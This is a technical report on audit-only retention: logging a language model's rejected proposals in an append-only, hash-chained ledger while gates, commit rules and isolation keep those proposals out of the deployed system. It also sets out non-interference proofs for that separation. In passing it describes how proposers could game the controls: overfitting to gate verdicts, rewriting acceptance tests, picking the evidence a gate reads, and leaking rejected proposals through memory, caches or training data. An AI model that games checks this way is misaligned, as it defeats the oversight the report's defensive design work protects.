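# Keeping an AI Model's Rejected Proposals as Audit Evidence Without Letting Them Change the Deployed System

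## What it means to record a model's proposal without acting on it

A language model can suggest changes to a system already in use, such as a new rule in a rule set, a reworded prompt, or an edit to a program. Some of these suggestions are bad, and a test or a reviewer rejects them. Under a policy called audit-only retention, the organisation running the system can keep the rejected suggestions as evidence for auditors while ensuring that they cannot change the system.

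Suppose an insurer uses forty written rules to route each claim to fast payment, an ordinary adjuster or a specialist. The rule set is the deployed artifact, the fixed system in use whose behaviour the insurer wants to protect. Once a month a language model, the proposer, reads a sample of recent claims and suggests one change. In March it suggests sending every water-damage claim under £2,000 to fast payment. Its hypothesis is that this would help because small leaks rarely need an inspection and are clogging the adjusters' queue. The suggested rule and its hypothesis together make up the proposal.

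The proposal goes to the gate, a test or review that the proposer cannot influence. Here the gate is a program that runs the rule set with and without the new rule over 1,000 old claims whose right destination the insurer knows. These claims are a holdout, meaning the insurer has kept them from the proposer. The new rule shortens the queue, but it also sends 14 claims for recurring leaks to fast payment when they needed a specialist, which is more than the insurer's limit of five. The gate rejects the proposal, and a program writes the rule, the hypothesis, the test result and the reason for rejection into the ledger, a record that takes new entries but no edits or deletions. In April the forty rules still route claims exactly as they did in February.

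Two updates happen at each decision. Write A for the artifact in use, A′ for the version with the proposed change, and L for the ledger:

- A becomes A′ if the gate passes A′, and otherwise stays A.
- L becomes L plus one entry, whatever the gate decides.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) give nearly this rule for A in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*. Their system repairs errors in optimisation models written by a language model. A repaired version replaces the existing one only if its code runs and it passes an audit against the original problem.

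The rule for L also applies in a related problem, controlling the single actions of an AI agent. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that every approval, rejection or escalation of a proposed action appends exactly one entry to the audit log. The entry for a refusal includes a message and identifies an invariant, a condition that the system must always satisfy. The records are kept in the same way, but they concern single actions rather than changes to a system. A check that refuses an agent's proposal to pay one claim stops one payment, and it can examine the facts of that claim. A routing rule will apply to claims nobody has filed yet, so the gate can only judge it on a sample. Single actions mostly do not raise this problem of evidence, so this report discusses them below only where their records work the same way.

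### Four policies for a rejected proposal

Nothing in the two updates settles who may read L afterwards. The insurer has four options.

Discarding rejected proposals leaves nothing to store or protect and prevents them from entering the deployed system later, but then nobody can establish how many rules the model suggested or why a given rule is missing.

**Audit-only retention** stores the proposal where auditors can read it but the proposer, the gate and the deployed artifact cannot access it. The insurer keeps the evidence, and the proposal has no automatic route back into the system. Because the proposer has no access to the record of March's failure, it may suggest the same rule in May, and the insurer would have to test it again. A rejected proposal can still influence the system through people. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (2026) describes a data-integration pipeline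 in which a deterministic controller checks each mapping that a model suggests, and blocked mappings become review items. Someone who reads one may well think of a better mapping. Audit-only retention allows this, provided the new mapping goes through the gate like any other.

Under **feedback use**, the proposer sees its rejected proposals. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a research agent that works this way. A change that fails to beat the current version is removed from the code, but its motivation, exact content and result stay in a research log. The agent reads this log before its next attempt and uses it as its main memory between sessions. Later proposals can then avoid or repair earlier mistakes. However, the proposer may also learn about the test from the gate's verdicts, and end up with rules that suit those 1,000 old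 claims better than they suit claims in general.

**Lineage reuse** goes further by using the rejected candidate as the starting point for new ones. A change that fails alone may succeed with one more adjustment, but a series of small, harmless-looking steps could also bring into use most of a candidate that the gate once rejected. The shared research record in *Agora* (2026) comes close to this policy, although it has no deployed system to protect. Over almost twelve days, automated workers repeatedly picked a parent version from the record, made one change, measured the result and published it. Of 1,124 scored contributions, 232 beat every earlier score, and the other 892 stayed in the same record.

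The insurer's example shows how easily a rejected rule can influence a later one. If the model is told why the March rule failed, it might propose in April to fast-track water damage claims under £2,000 unless the customer has claimed for a leak in the past two years. That rule could be excellent, or it could just happen to exclude the 14 claims in the holdout. Running the same 1,000 claims through the gate again can't reliably distinguish between these possibilities. If the April rule were deployed, the artifact would contain a rule derived from the March proposal, even though that proposal never changed the artifact directly.

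### Why choose the restrictive policy

One reason to record a model's proposals without acting on them is to keep the deployed system fixed, so that its certification still applies. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) asked language models to decide eligibility under rules with nested exceptions. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's score on their construction-insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100%, though the prompt, test program and model version name stayed the same. The change was an improvement, but anyone who had certified the March system was relying on a different one by April. Their alternative is to have language models write the rules and a deterministic engine apply them, so that people can review the uncertain part, the writing, before anything goes live. Their company, Aethis, makes that engine, so the comparison calls for some care. The score change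 is a simple before-and-after measurement that supports freezing the deployed system, but it has no bearing on who should read the ledger of rejected proposals.

Organisations also need to reconstruct their decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical changes to the people who approved them. Its example is a bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. Months later, the bank's risk team needs to know which version was live, which prompt templates it used and who authorised any emergency fixes, but the answers are scattered across configuration files and email threads. Keeping rejected proposals adds to such a record what the organisation considered and declined. An insurer asked why small leaks wait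 three weeks for an adjuster could produce the March entry.

The record of a proposal can easily be lost. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research loop in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code decides whether they work. One rule had passed two rounds of testing and was due for its single permitted run on the final holdout, but its frozen specification had been kept in a temporary folder and no longer existed. Zhang rebuilt the specification and checked that it reproduced an earlier result to six decimal places before going ahead. The loop now stores the specification with the ledger.

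The last reason to record rejected proposals is to count what the model tried, as this rule's later results illustrate. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to variability, was 2.94 and 3.34 in the first two rounds. It fell to 0.26 on the holdout, and the rule was recorded as rejected. Good early scores are unsurprising when a model can keep proposing rules. If a gate passes a worthless rule 5% of the time, the chance that it passes at least one of twenty worthless, unrelated proposals is about 64%. A reader who sees only the successful rule cannot correct for the number of attempts. Rejections are not rare, and the gate in *Admitted Is Not Effective* (2026) rejected 34 of 89 proposed rules.

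A tally alone would give the number of entries, but nobody could use it to check whether fifty entries were fifty ideas or one idea with fifty settings. Zhang's loop addresses this by rejecting duplicates and near-duplicates before they use up a trial. Its admission check has to compare each new proposal with earlier ones in the record, so the loop falls somewhat short of strict audit-only retention.

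Some systems keep a complete log of proposals but have no independent check on which ones are accepted. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes an automated loop that records accepted, discarded and crashed attempts in an append-only log, but the agent itself gives the verdict on each attempt. An auditor could rely on such a log to establish what the agent tried, but would need other evidence to determine whether it judged the results correctly.

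A ledger provides both the history and the count, even if the team shows it to the proposer. Keeping the ledger only for audit also ensures that earlier rejections cannot have shaped an accepted change through the record. This makes the count easier to use, since the 64% above assumes that proposals do not respond to previous test results. Whether this is worth giving up the lessons in the rejected proposals depends on how much a proposer learns from them, which would have to be measured by experiment.

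### Champions, shadows and locked algorithms

Banks were testing alternatives to their deployed systems long before language models could write them. In champion and challenger testing, the existing decision strategy is the champion, and a challenger differs from it in some defined way, such as a lower threshold for granting credit. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for examining credit card lenders, describes software that tries challengers on a portion of accounts and applies the champion to the rest. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* dates the company's own such product, TRIAD, to the mid-1980s, and mentions insurers who test claims-processing rules in the same way. A losing challenger doesn't replace the champion, but it has already been used to decide real cases, typically under 10% of them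 according to FICO, so the rejected strategy has already affected some customers.

Shadow deployment removes that exposure. The operator sends the candidate a copy of live traffic and collects its answers for comparison but, as Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* specifies, returns none of them to users. Facebook (2008) used an early form of this method, the "dark launch", to find out whether its servers would cope before it opened its chat service to 70 million people. Ordinary Facebook pages contacted the chat servers and simulated sending messages while showing nothing on screen. ezrules' *Shadow Deployment*, the documentation of a rule engine, applies the idea to decisions and describes a setup very close to the insurer's. The engine evaluates each incoming event under the production rules and returns the result to the caller. It also evaluates the event under the candidate rules, but sends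 that result only to a log. The documentation advises trying a rule on historical data first, as the insurer's gate did, and then in shadow, because current traffic may differ from the past in ways that matter.

The insistence on a fixed system comes from medical regulation. Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) relays a definition of a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not learn with use. Every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by then was locked before it went on sale. This suited the agency, which usually wanted validation of a frozen design, according to Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019). In its discussion paper of April 2019, the FDA considered which later modifications should need a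 new submission, including changes that significantly affect a device's performance and changes to its intended use. Locking applies only to the device patients use, so the manufacturer can still try out and drop any number of modifications in the meantime.

In all of these fields people wrote the alternatives, and there were seldom very many, but language models can produce many more. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), by Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presented an early loop of this kind called OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). The model receives a task description along with earlier solutions and their scores, and writes new solutions. A program scores these, and the best go into the next round's prompt. When the solutions are themselves prompts, the model stops seeing the low-scoring ones. OPRO works entirely by feeding results back to the model, and it has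 no deployed system to protect from that feedback.

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, applied a similar loop to program code. An agent edits one file, which defines and trains a small language model. A separate file, which the agent must not edit, contains the code that prepares the data and evaluates the result. Each training run lasts five minutes, so about twelve fit in an hour, and produces a single number measuring how well the model predicts text held out from training. The loop keeps the edit if this number improves and discards it otherwise. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that one two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

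Autoresearch removes failed edits from the code, but they can still influence later edits because, as Karpathy describes it, the agent is "learning from previous experiments". An audit-only version would remove failed edits in the same way, but would give each new experiment to an agent that had never seen the log. This version would presumably repeat experiments more often, and it might not have found all 20 improvements.

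## How the record is kept apart from the deployed system

Autoresearch tries out each edit in the working program. An insurer cannot route real claims under a bad rule while it waits for a score, so in this design the model never edits the live rules. It produces text, which programs and reviewers test on a copy of the artifact. Only one small component, called the writer below, has permission to change the deployed version.

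### From proposal to decision

A proposal arrives as data in a fixed format. The insurer's model might fill in a form with the text of the new rule, the hypothesis, the version of the rule set it read and the claims it relied on. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), which tests lessons before an agent adds them to its memory, also stores each lesson in a fixed format, a JSON object (a set of labelled fields) with one field for the situations where the lesson applies. A program can refuse anything that does not fit the form, and the model's text stays in a field that other programs read but never run.

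In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026), a language model proposes short lessons to add to the prompts of a team of investing agents. Before anyone judges a lesson's merit, a program rejects it if it is over 300 characters, contains words such as "always" or "override", or is addressed to the Risk Manager or the Position Reviewer. The program logs both accepted and rejected lessons, with reasons.

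These checks should also protect the gate. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) gives the example of a change to software that validates bank account numbers. The model's code must stay inside one folder and leave the acceptance tests unchanged, so the model cannot pass by rewriting them. The example also shows that such checks can miss behavior nobody specified. If neither the requirement nor the tests mention account numbers typed in lowercase, one version of the code may accept them and another may reject them, and both will pass.

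The gate may combine code with a person or a second language model, in which case someone has to decide which prevails when they disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that improves prompts. Four code checks run before a language model audits the change, and a rejection by the code stands even if the auditor accepts. Over roughly fifty iterations, the code checks logged 13 rejections or reversions. The paper counts each as a bad change prevented, but a count of rejections cannot show how many good changes the checks also stopped.

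A program appends an entry to the ledger whatever the gate decides. The writer receives the candidate only if the gate accepts it, and it must be the same candidate that the gate tested. *FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces this match when preparing hospitals' data for joint training without pooling the records. Agents propose data formats and conversion code, but the system accepts a file only with a verification record tied to the file's digest, a value computed from its exact contents. If one character changes after the test, the file's digest no longer matches the one in the record.

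If the gate crashes or the test data fail to load, the safe response is to leave the artifact unchanged. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PayPal's language-model gateway handles its own policies this way, keeping the last working revision in force when an update fails to load. A crash therefore has the same result for the deployed system as a rejection. The ledger should still distinguish them, because an auditor who reads crashes as rejections will overestimate how many bad proposals the model made.

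### The commit rule

The optimisation-repair system of Wu and colleagues, called OPT-Kraken, has the most explicit version of the rule for changing the artifact:

- zₜ₊₁ = ẑₜ, if Exec(Ŝₜ) = PASS and Audit(P, O, D, zₜ, ẑₜ) = PASS
- zₜ₊₁ = zₜ, otherwise

At step t, the system holds a pair zₜ = (Mₜ, Sₜ), where Mₜ is a mathematical model and Sₜ is the code that solves it. A hat marks a candidate, so ẑₜ = (M̂ₜ, Ŝₜ) is the proposed replacement. Exec runs the candidate's code and checks that it returns an answer in the required format. Audit compares the candidate with the problem as a person described it (P), the requirements extracted from that description (O), and the problem's data (D). Audit also takes the current pair zₜ as input because it must check that the repair preserved whatever was already right.

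One of the paper's examples shows why the rule needs both tests. A problem requires 5B ≥ 2A, but the model and the code both contain 5B ≤ 2A. The code runs and returns an answer, so Exec alone would pass it. Only a comparison with the original problem reveals the reversed sign.

For small repairs, OPT-Kraken also limits in advance what a candidate may change. A fixed program writes a contract with five parts: the places the repair may write to (W), the places it may only read (R), the intended effect (E), the content it must preserve (K) and the acceptance tests (V). The change must fall entirely within W and leave everything in K as it was. In the example, the sign belongs to W, and the profits and capacities belong to K. The insurer could write a similar contract that lets the model add a routing rule but not change the rules for suspected fraud.

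The rule blocks every change that fails a test, but a bad change can pass the tests. When Wu and colleagues used OPT-Kraken on the output of four existing systems, it corrected between 16.6% and 36.9% of the wrong answers and spoiled between 0.6% and 1.0% of the right ones. Each of the spoiled answers had passed both Exec and Audit.

Their rule also doesn't specify where the next candidate comes from. If no earlier repair succeeds, OPT-Kraken makes one last attempt, starting from the problem and the retained pair. *When Should Agents Remember?* has a similar commit rule, with thresholds in place of pass marks, but it rewrites the conditions under which a failed lesson applies and tries the lesson again. Both systems leave their state unchanged after a rejection, but the second does a small amount of lineage reuse within a single step, because the revised lesson descends directly from the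 rejected one.

### Ways of enforcing the rule

A written commit rule is only as effective as the software that stops the model from bypassing it. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) catalogue thirteen ways to combine a language model with a rule engine, a program that draws conclusions from explicit rules.

| Pattern | What the model does | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
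| 1. Model as Sensor | Reads documents and reports facts with quotations | Accept or reject each fact |
| 2. Model as Author | Drafts rules or tests | Check the draft, which a person may then adopt |
| 3. Model as Translator | Turns questions into queries, and proofs into prose | Answer the query |
| 4. Model Proposes, Rules Dispose | Proposes an answer or action | Admit, refuse or narrow it |
| 5. Rules Steer the Model | Answers one question at a time | Choose each question and its context |
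| 6. Critique and Repair | Tries again after a failed check | Identify the fault and limit the retries |
| 7. Division by Competence | Assesses the cases that the rules leave open | Settle all other cases |
| 8. Model as Hypothesis Generator | Suggests possible causes | Test each one |
| 9. Model as Critic of the Rules | Reviews rules and conclusions | Open a review for a person |
| 10. Rules Teach the Model | Learns from labels and grades | Supply them |
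| 11. Rule-Governed Memory | Suggests what to remember | Admit, replace or withdraw it |
| 12. Model Selects, Rules Write | Picks passages and words around a value | Insert the exact passage or value |
| 13. Fail-Safe Union | Gives a verdict that can only tighten the outcome | Combine verdicts and treat silence as caution |

All the patterns share five invariants. The engine treats model text as data and never runs it unchecked. The system keeps every answer as a dated observation, with the prompt, model and inputs that produced it. Rules determine which statements count and what happens next. Acceptance depends on evidence that a rule can check, and the model's confidence is just another stored number. The system treats a failed call, a badly formatted reply, an unclear judgement and a logical "unknown" as four different results.

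The first invariant works by changing what the system records as true. Suppose a model has to tell an applicant, Nora, which documents a master's programme requires. It can propose looking up the requirements, sending Nora an offer of admission, or finishing. If it proposes the offer, the engine stores the fact that the model proposed it, and a rule then blocks the offer because this task does not permit offers. The stored fact is correct whether or not anyone should send the offer. A ledger of rejected proposals consists of such facts, so it can hold many bad rules without containing any instructions.

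Pattern 8 applies the same principle to explanations, so a hypothesis "never becomes a fact". In the paper's bank example, a ledger and a statement differ by 40 francs, the model suggests five causes, and a rule discards any whose amount is not 40. Four remain, including an unrecorded deposit that would have moved the balance in the wrong direction. These go to a person as questions, so the weak rule takes up some of that person's time but doesn't corrupt anything.

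The catalogue has measurements for some patterns but only one demonstration run each for patterns 4 and 8. It also describes ways such designs fail in practice, including two faults that could be present even when the ledger looks impressive. In a "Decorative Check", a program computes and records a test result that affects nothing. In a "Silent Rule Override", code outside the rules alters a verdict before it reaches the rules. Handschuh and colleagues found a silent override in a system built for a hackathon, where a helper function recorded "yes" whenever the judging model was unreachable.

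*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) tests an external gate between a model and a release. A local model with four billion parameters and frozen weights chose which sensor reading a machine's controller should use and whether to count it as positive or negative. A wrong sign can make a stabilising controller amplify errors. The gate ignores the model's confidence and releases a plan only if both the reading and its sign follow from the written requirement under a fixed grammar. On 22 tasks that had no correct answer, the model marked a plan as finished 21 times, and the gate rejected all 21.

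None of the 83 plans released in the main test was wrong, though one of 146 in later tests was. İşcan also replaced the model's output with an empty plan and got the same 83 releases, so the model contributed nothing to the released plans on these tasks. The gate reads only the parts of the requirement that the plan cites as evidence, so it misses contradictions in uncited sentences. This gives a proposer that chooses the evidence some influence over the verdict, even without access to the gate's code. The insurer avoids this by having the gate pick its own claims.

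Recording can also interfere with deciding, for instance if a slow log delays an urgent action. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) separates the two in a design for mobile networks, where a planning agent proposes actions such as putting a quiet transmitter to sleep. The system writes its full audit record after the decision, and that record cannot alter the outcome. Every final decision also gets a minimal record, in case a crash prevents the system from writing the full one. An insurer that changes its rules once a month has time to require the ledger entry before the writer acts.

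*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a program that tracks which phase a piece of software work has reached. If a human reviewer rejects the work, the program logs an event called HITL_REJECTED (for "human in the loop") with the time and the reviewer's identity, and sends the work back for another attempt. Ordinary code checks the conditions for entering the next phase, so the agent cannot advance by persuasion. The log records the rejection, but the rejected work remains active and continues from that point.

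The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, described in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), can store evidence without letting it change a research agent's beliefs. The agent investigates questions in materials science and keeps a registry of hypotheses, each with a belief, the probability the agent currently assigns to it. When the agent attaches evidence to a hypothesis, it must certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. Without that certificate, the registry stores computational or analytical evidence as insufficient and leaves the belief unchanged. The registry allows a verdict of "supported" only when the belief is at least 0.8, and "refuted" only when it is 0.2 or below. One hypothesis became eligible for refutation when a piece of evidence lowered its belief from an initial 0.35 to 0.16.

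In three runs with the protocol, the agent regularly went from test to evidence to a revised belief. In three runs of an agent that only planned and replanned, 83% of the classified steps were tests and none was an explicit change of belief. This is good evidence that the protocol makes reasoning visible, but weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound, since the agent both supplies the new belief and certifies its own evidence. The protocol prevents uncertified evidence from changing a belief, but it is designed to let failed hypotheses shape later ones. The agent can read the whole registry, and in one run two refuted hypotheses redirected its search towards an exception that became part of the final rule.

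Most of these systems return rejections to the proposer in some form. Handschuh and colleagues put the reason for a refusal into the model's next prompt, Liu and colleagues send it to the planner, and Madatha returns the rejected work to the coding agent. These systems show how to protect an artifact from a rejected proposal. Audit-only retention needs the same protection plus a barrier between the ledger and the proposer.

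### What an entry contains

An auditor needs to know more than that a proposal was rejected. Liu and colleagues' system returns a typed reject receipt, which takes the reason from a fixed list so that a program can sort and count rejections. The possible reasons are out-of-date information, a conflict with another action, an invalid plan for undoing the change, disagreement over the risk, an unmet precondition, too small a budget for gathering evidence, a verifier's veto, and a service requirement that the action cannot satisfy. The receipt also identifies the attempt and its parent request, lists the conditions that the attempt violated, and contains a digest of the state that the system evaluated.

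Other fields in the receipt help the planner: whether and when it may retry, a repair hint, and the range of acceptable values. These fields are the most valuable part of the receipt when it is used as feedback, but under audit-only retention they may be stored in the ledger and not sent to the proposer, because a range of acceptable values effectively describes how to pass the gate.

*From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026), an audit of code written by language models, adds that a record should include the test version and keep unknown outcomes marked as unknown. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) lists fields that show how a decision affected the system, including the version the proposal was based on and hashes of the state before and after an admitted action. A hash, like FedReady's digest, is a fingerprint that a fixed function such as SHA-256 computes from a file. The same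 contents always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one.

The entry below puts these fields together for the insurer. All of its details are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Invented ledger entry |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 47, 3 June, 09:14 |
| Proposal | "Send a claim under £1,500 to fast payment if the customer has held the policy for at least three years." |
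| Hypothesis | Small claims from long-standing customers rarely need an adjuster |
| Proposer | Model version R-2.3, prompt hash 51d0…9e3b |
| Evidence given to the model | 400 claims from May, file hash c8a4…12f6 |
| Candidate rule set | Hash b92d…e617 |
| Gate | Test program version 12, run on a holdout of 1,000 claims |
| Limits | Overall accuracy must rise, and no group's may fall by more than 0.02 |
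| Overall accuracy | 0.90 before, 0.91 after (900 and 910 correct out of 1,000) |
| Accuracy on tenants' claims | 0.88 before, 0.80 after (88 and 80 correct out of 100) |
| Decision | Rejected |
| Reason | GROUP_LOSS: tenants fell by 0.08, limit 0.02 |
| Deployed rule set before | Hash 7c1e…40ab |
| Deployed rule set after | Hash 7c1e…40ab |
| Hash of entry 46 | e03f…77c2 |

The proposal gets 18 more decisions right among the 900 claims from other customers and eight fewer among the 100 from tenants, so it looks like an improvement overall. If the log contained only the overall score, an auditor couldn't tell why the insurer rejected the proposal. The entry should also include the number of claims in each group, because a 0.08 fall in accuracy among 100 claims is weaker evidence than the same fall among 10,000.

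The two identical hashes show that the rejection did not change the deployed file, provided that a program read the live file both times. If it copied the earlier hash into the later field, the match is not evidence. The hash also covers only the components included in it. If the routing system consists of forty rules and a language model that reads each claim form, a hash of the rules would not reveal a change to the model's prompt. *Authority at Commit Time* therefore has a signed manifest with separate hashes for the model, prompt, tools and verifier. Even these hashes can miss a change when an outside company hosts the model, as Simpson, Kozak and Doake found when GPT-5.4's score changed but its version name did not.

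Entry 47 includes the hash of entry 46, and this link makes later tampering visible. Write eᵢ for the contents of entry i, hᵢ for its hash and H for the hash function. Then

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

so each hash depends on the one before it. If somebody changes the tenants' figure in entry 47 from 0.80 to 0.87, the recomputed h₄₇ no longer matches the copy stored in entry 48. Removing or reordering entries breaks the links in the same way. Zhang uses such a chain for the trading research loop, and a broken link stops the whole campaign.

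Someone who can rewrite the entire file can change an entry and recompute every later hash, and someone who deletes only the newest entries leaves a valid chain. The usual remedy is to regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the team, who can compare it with the log later. Madatha describes the control plane's log as hash-chained, but the verification procedure printed in the paper checks each line against a hash of that line alone. This check would catch a careless edit, but not a deleted line or an edit by someone who also recomputed the hash.

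The hashes make changes detectable, and permissions make the storage append-only. The program that records entries needs permission to add lines but not to edit or delete them, and the model needs none of these permissions. *Confining Nondeterminism* (2026) describes a design for automated research systems in which only the component that executes experiments can add to the record. If a model asserts that accuracy is 94%, the assertion can at most lead to a new test, and only the test's output enters the record. The insurer's ledger needs a slightly different rule because the model's own words are part of the evidence. The recording program enters the proposal and hypothesis as quotations and takes every number from the gate.

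### How a rejected proposal can still have an effect

Entry 47 cannot reach the writer, but copies of its contents may spread through the insurer's other systems in at least six ordinary ways.

Many agents keep notes between sessions. If the proposer shares this memory with the gate or the logging program, it can still read the June rejection in July. The safeguard is to start each session with an empty memory and keep any lasting state outside the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the subordinate agents are stateless, and the controlling program manages the current prompt and a scorecard, which together hold everything that persists. For strict audit-only retention, the scorecard would have to leave out the failed candidates.

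A cache stores an earlier answer so that it doesn't have to be computed again. Suppose the gate runs the candidate rules on claim 8812 and stores "fast payment" under that claim number. If the live system reads from the same cache when the claim is reopened, it will return the rejected rule's answer even though the live rules never changed. Separate caches for testing and production prevent this, as does including the hash of the rule set in the label of each stored answer. Stored model replies need similar care because software such as that of Handschuh and colleagues replays an earlier reply to identical requests until someone asks for a fresh one.

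Companies also build searchable indexes of their documents so that language models can retrieve passages from them. An indexing program that crawls the ledger's folder will pick up the sentence about customers of three years' standing, and an assistant may later quote it to an adjuster as company policy. The ledger therefore belongs in storage that the indexing program cannot access. The system can also filter what retrieval returns. In the Rule-Governed Memory pattern, rules select the current, accepted statements for each step, and the system sends the model exactly those and records which ones it sent.

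The record can most directly influence the deployed system through later prompts, because a developer may paste recent failures into them to help the model. In *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), models proposed rejected edits again at a rate of 0.30, even with earlier attempts visible in the prompt. Repeating the identifiers of those edits without explanation lowered the rate by only 0.06, but restating that the edits were already in use or had failed lowered it to 0.09. Stating an edit's status can therefore change what a model proposes, so including it in a prompt moves the record from audit-only retention to feedback use. To prevent this, a program assembles each prompt from a short list of permitted sources, such as the deployed rules and this month's claims, and stores the prompt's hash in the ledger so that an auditor can check a saved copy against it.

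Rejected proposals can reach a model's weights through training data. A team that fine-tunes its next proposer on "all model outputs since January" will include entry 47, possibly with the gate's reason attached. This is easy to miss because a new proposer does not usually have to pass the gate that protects the rule set. Freezing the weights, as İşcan did, keeps rejected proposals out of them for as long as the model stays in use. When the team retrains, it should build the training set from approved folders rather than filter out the ledger's entries afterwards, because a filter that matches hashes will miss a paraphrase.

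Finally, a person who reads entry 47 may write a similar rule by hand. The insurer can restrict access to people who do not write rules, and log who opens an entry, but both measures have drawbacks if the best reviewers are also the best rule writers. It is more important to send handwritten rules through the gate too, on a form with a field for any ledger entry that inspired them. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, a person can review a file of proposals, and the program then applies that file instead of asking the model for a new set. The insurer could use such a file for human proposals too, as long as the gate tests it first.

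### The legitimate way back

A rejected idea may be worth reconsidering. Suppose that in September a reviewer submits the rule from entry 47 with an exception for tenants. This is a new proposal, so it gets its own number, hash and test. The 0.91 from June does not count towards its evaluation, because that score is for a different rule set.

*MECA* (2026), a system for constructing mathematical conjectures, ties each record of a passed check to one version of a conjecture. If the agent changes an assumption or the range of cases covered, the system creates a new version and cancels every earlier pass, along with any result that depended on those passes. Only a formatting change can leave the passes in place. FedReady likewise treats a repair as a new attempt, which cannot overwrite an earlier verification or skip a gate.

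The deployed rules may also have changed since June. If the insurer accepts two proposals on the same morning and deploys one, the other has been tested against a rule set that is no longer in force. Immediately before release, Liu and colleagues' system compares the version named in the approval with the current version and blocks the action if they differ. In a radio-network emulation, resending a command immediately after it was blocked raised on-time delivery from 77.3% to 89.9%.

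That kind of retry is harmless because the refusal had nothing to do with the command's merits. A retry after a failed accuracy test is riskier because each new attempt on the same holdout is another chance to pass by luck. Liu and colleagues limit the number of evaluations for each original request. Madatha allows three automatic attempts at a fix, but a human rejection resets the counter, so repeated rejections can allow any number of attempts. Whichever limit the insurer chooses, it should link resubmissions in the ledger so that an auditor can see that the September rule was the second try.

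The insurer can give the gate a list of the hashes of rejected candidates, without their text or scores, so that the gate does not retest exact repeats. If a proposal's hash is on the list and the deployed rules and the test are unchanged, the earlier result still stands, and a program can log the proposal as a duplicate. The list is a small exception to keeping the gate away from the record. It identifies only exact copies, so if the model changes £1,500 to £1,499, the hash will be different and the gate will have to run the test.

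## What can be proved about the separation

Each safeguard above closes one route from the ledger to the deployed rules. A proof could rule out all such routes at once, at least in a mathematical model of the system. The property to prove comes from computer security, where *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) calls it non-interference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see.

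Their test compares any sequence of commands w with p(w), the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. Non-interference holds if, for every w, the second group sees the same output after w as after p(w). For example, suppose the commands in question create, change and delete a file that did not exist at the start. If they do not interfere with a particular user, the system will keep reporting to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done to it.

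A conditional version in the same paper suits a gate well. In it, a user issues a command without permission, a second user grants the permission, and the first user issues the command again. Everyone must then see exactly what they would have seen if the first attempt had never happened. A rejected proposal is like the first attempt, and a resubmission that passes is like the second. The insurer needs an exception for auditors, who must be able to see the first attempt. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) allows for this by dividing a system into domains and listing which may influence which. Under audit-only retention, rejected proposals may influence what auditors see, but not the proposer, the gate or the deployed artifact.

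### Deriving the strong form

Suppose the insurer could run the same year twice, starting with the same forty rules and receiving the same claims. In the second run, someone replaces March's rejected proposal with a different one that the gate also rejects, then lets the system continue. Under the strong form of the guarantee, both runs have the same deployed rules at every step.

Write Aₜ for the deployed rules at step t, pₜ for the proposal, and xₜ for everything else that the proposer and the gate receive, such as claims. The model has three parts:

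- The proposer computes pₜ = P(Aₜ, xₜ).
- The gate computes its verdict as G(Aₜ, pₜ, xₜ).
- Aₜ₊₁ is Aₜ with pₜ applied if the verdict is a pass, and Aₜ otherwise.

The last part is the commit rule. The first two contain the assumption that neither the proposer nor the gate reads the rejected entries, and the result depends on that assumption.

The proof is by induction. Both runs start with the same rules. Suppose they still have the same rules at step t. If the replaced proposal is at this step, the gate rejects both versions, so both runs keep their rules. At any other step, the proposer receives the same inputs in both runs and makes the same proposal. The gate then also receives the same inputs and gives the same verdict, so the rules match at step t + 1.

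Rushby's "unwinding theorem" is a general form of this argument. It reduces a claim about every possible history to three conditions on single steps:

- An action that must not influence an observer leaves that observer's view unchanged. The commit rule ensures this for rejections.
- Two states that look the same to the observer still look the same after the same action. This is where the insurer needs the assumption about what the proposer and gate read.
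- States that look the same produce the same outputs. Two systems with the same forty rules must therefore route a claim identically, which they might not do if testing and production shared a cache.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs could diverge by chance. The proof above avoids this problem if xₜ includes the random draws. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) instead compares the probabilities of what an observer sees. The authors prove a probabilistic form of non-interference for a small programming language in which people can write AI agents, and check the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step.

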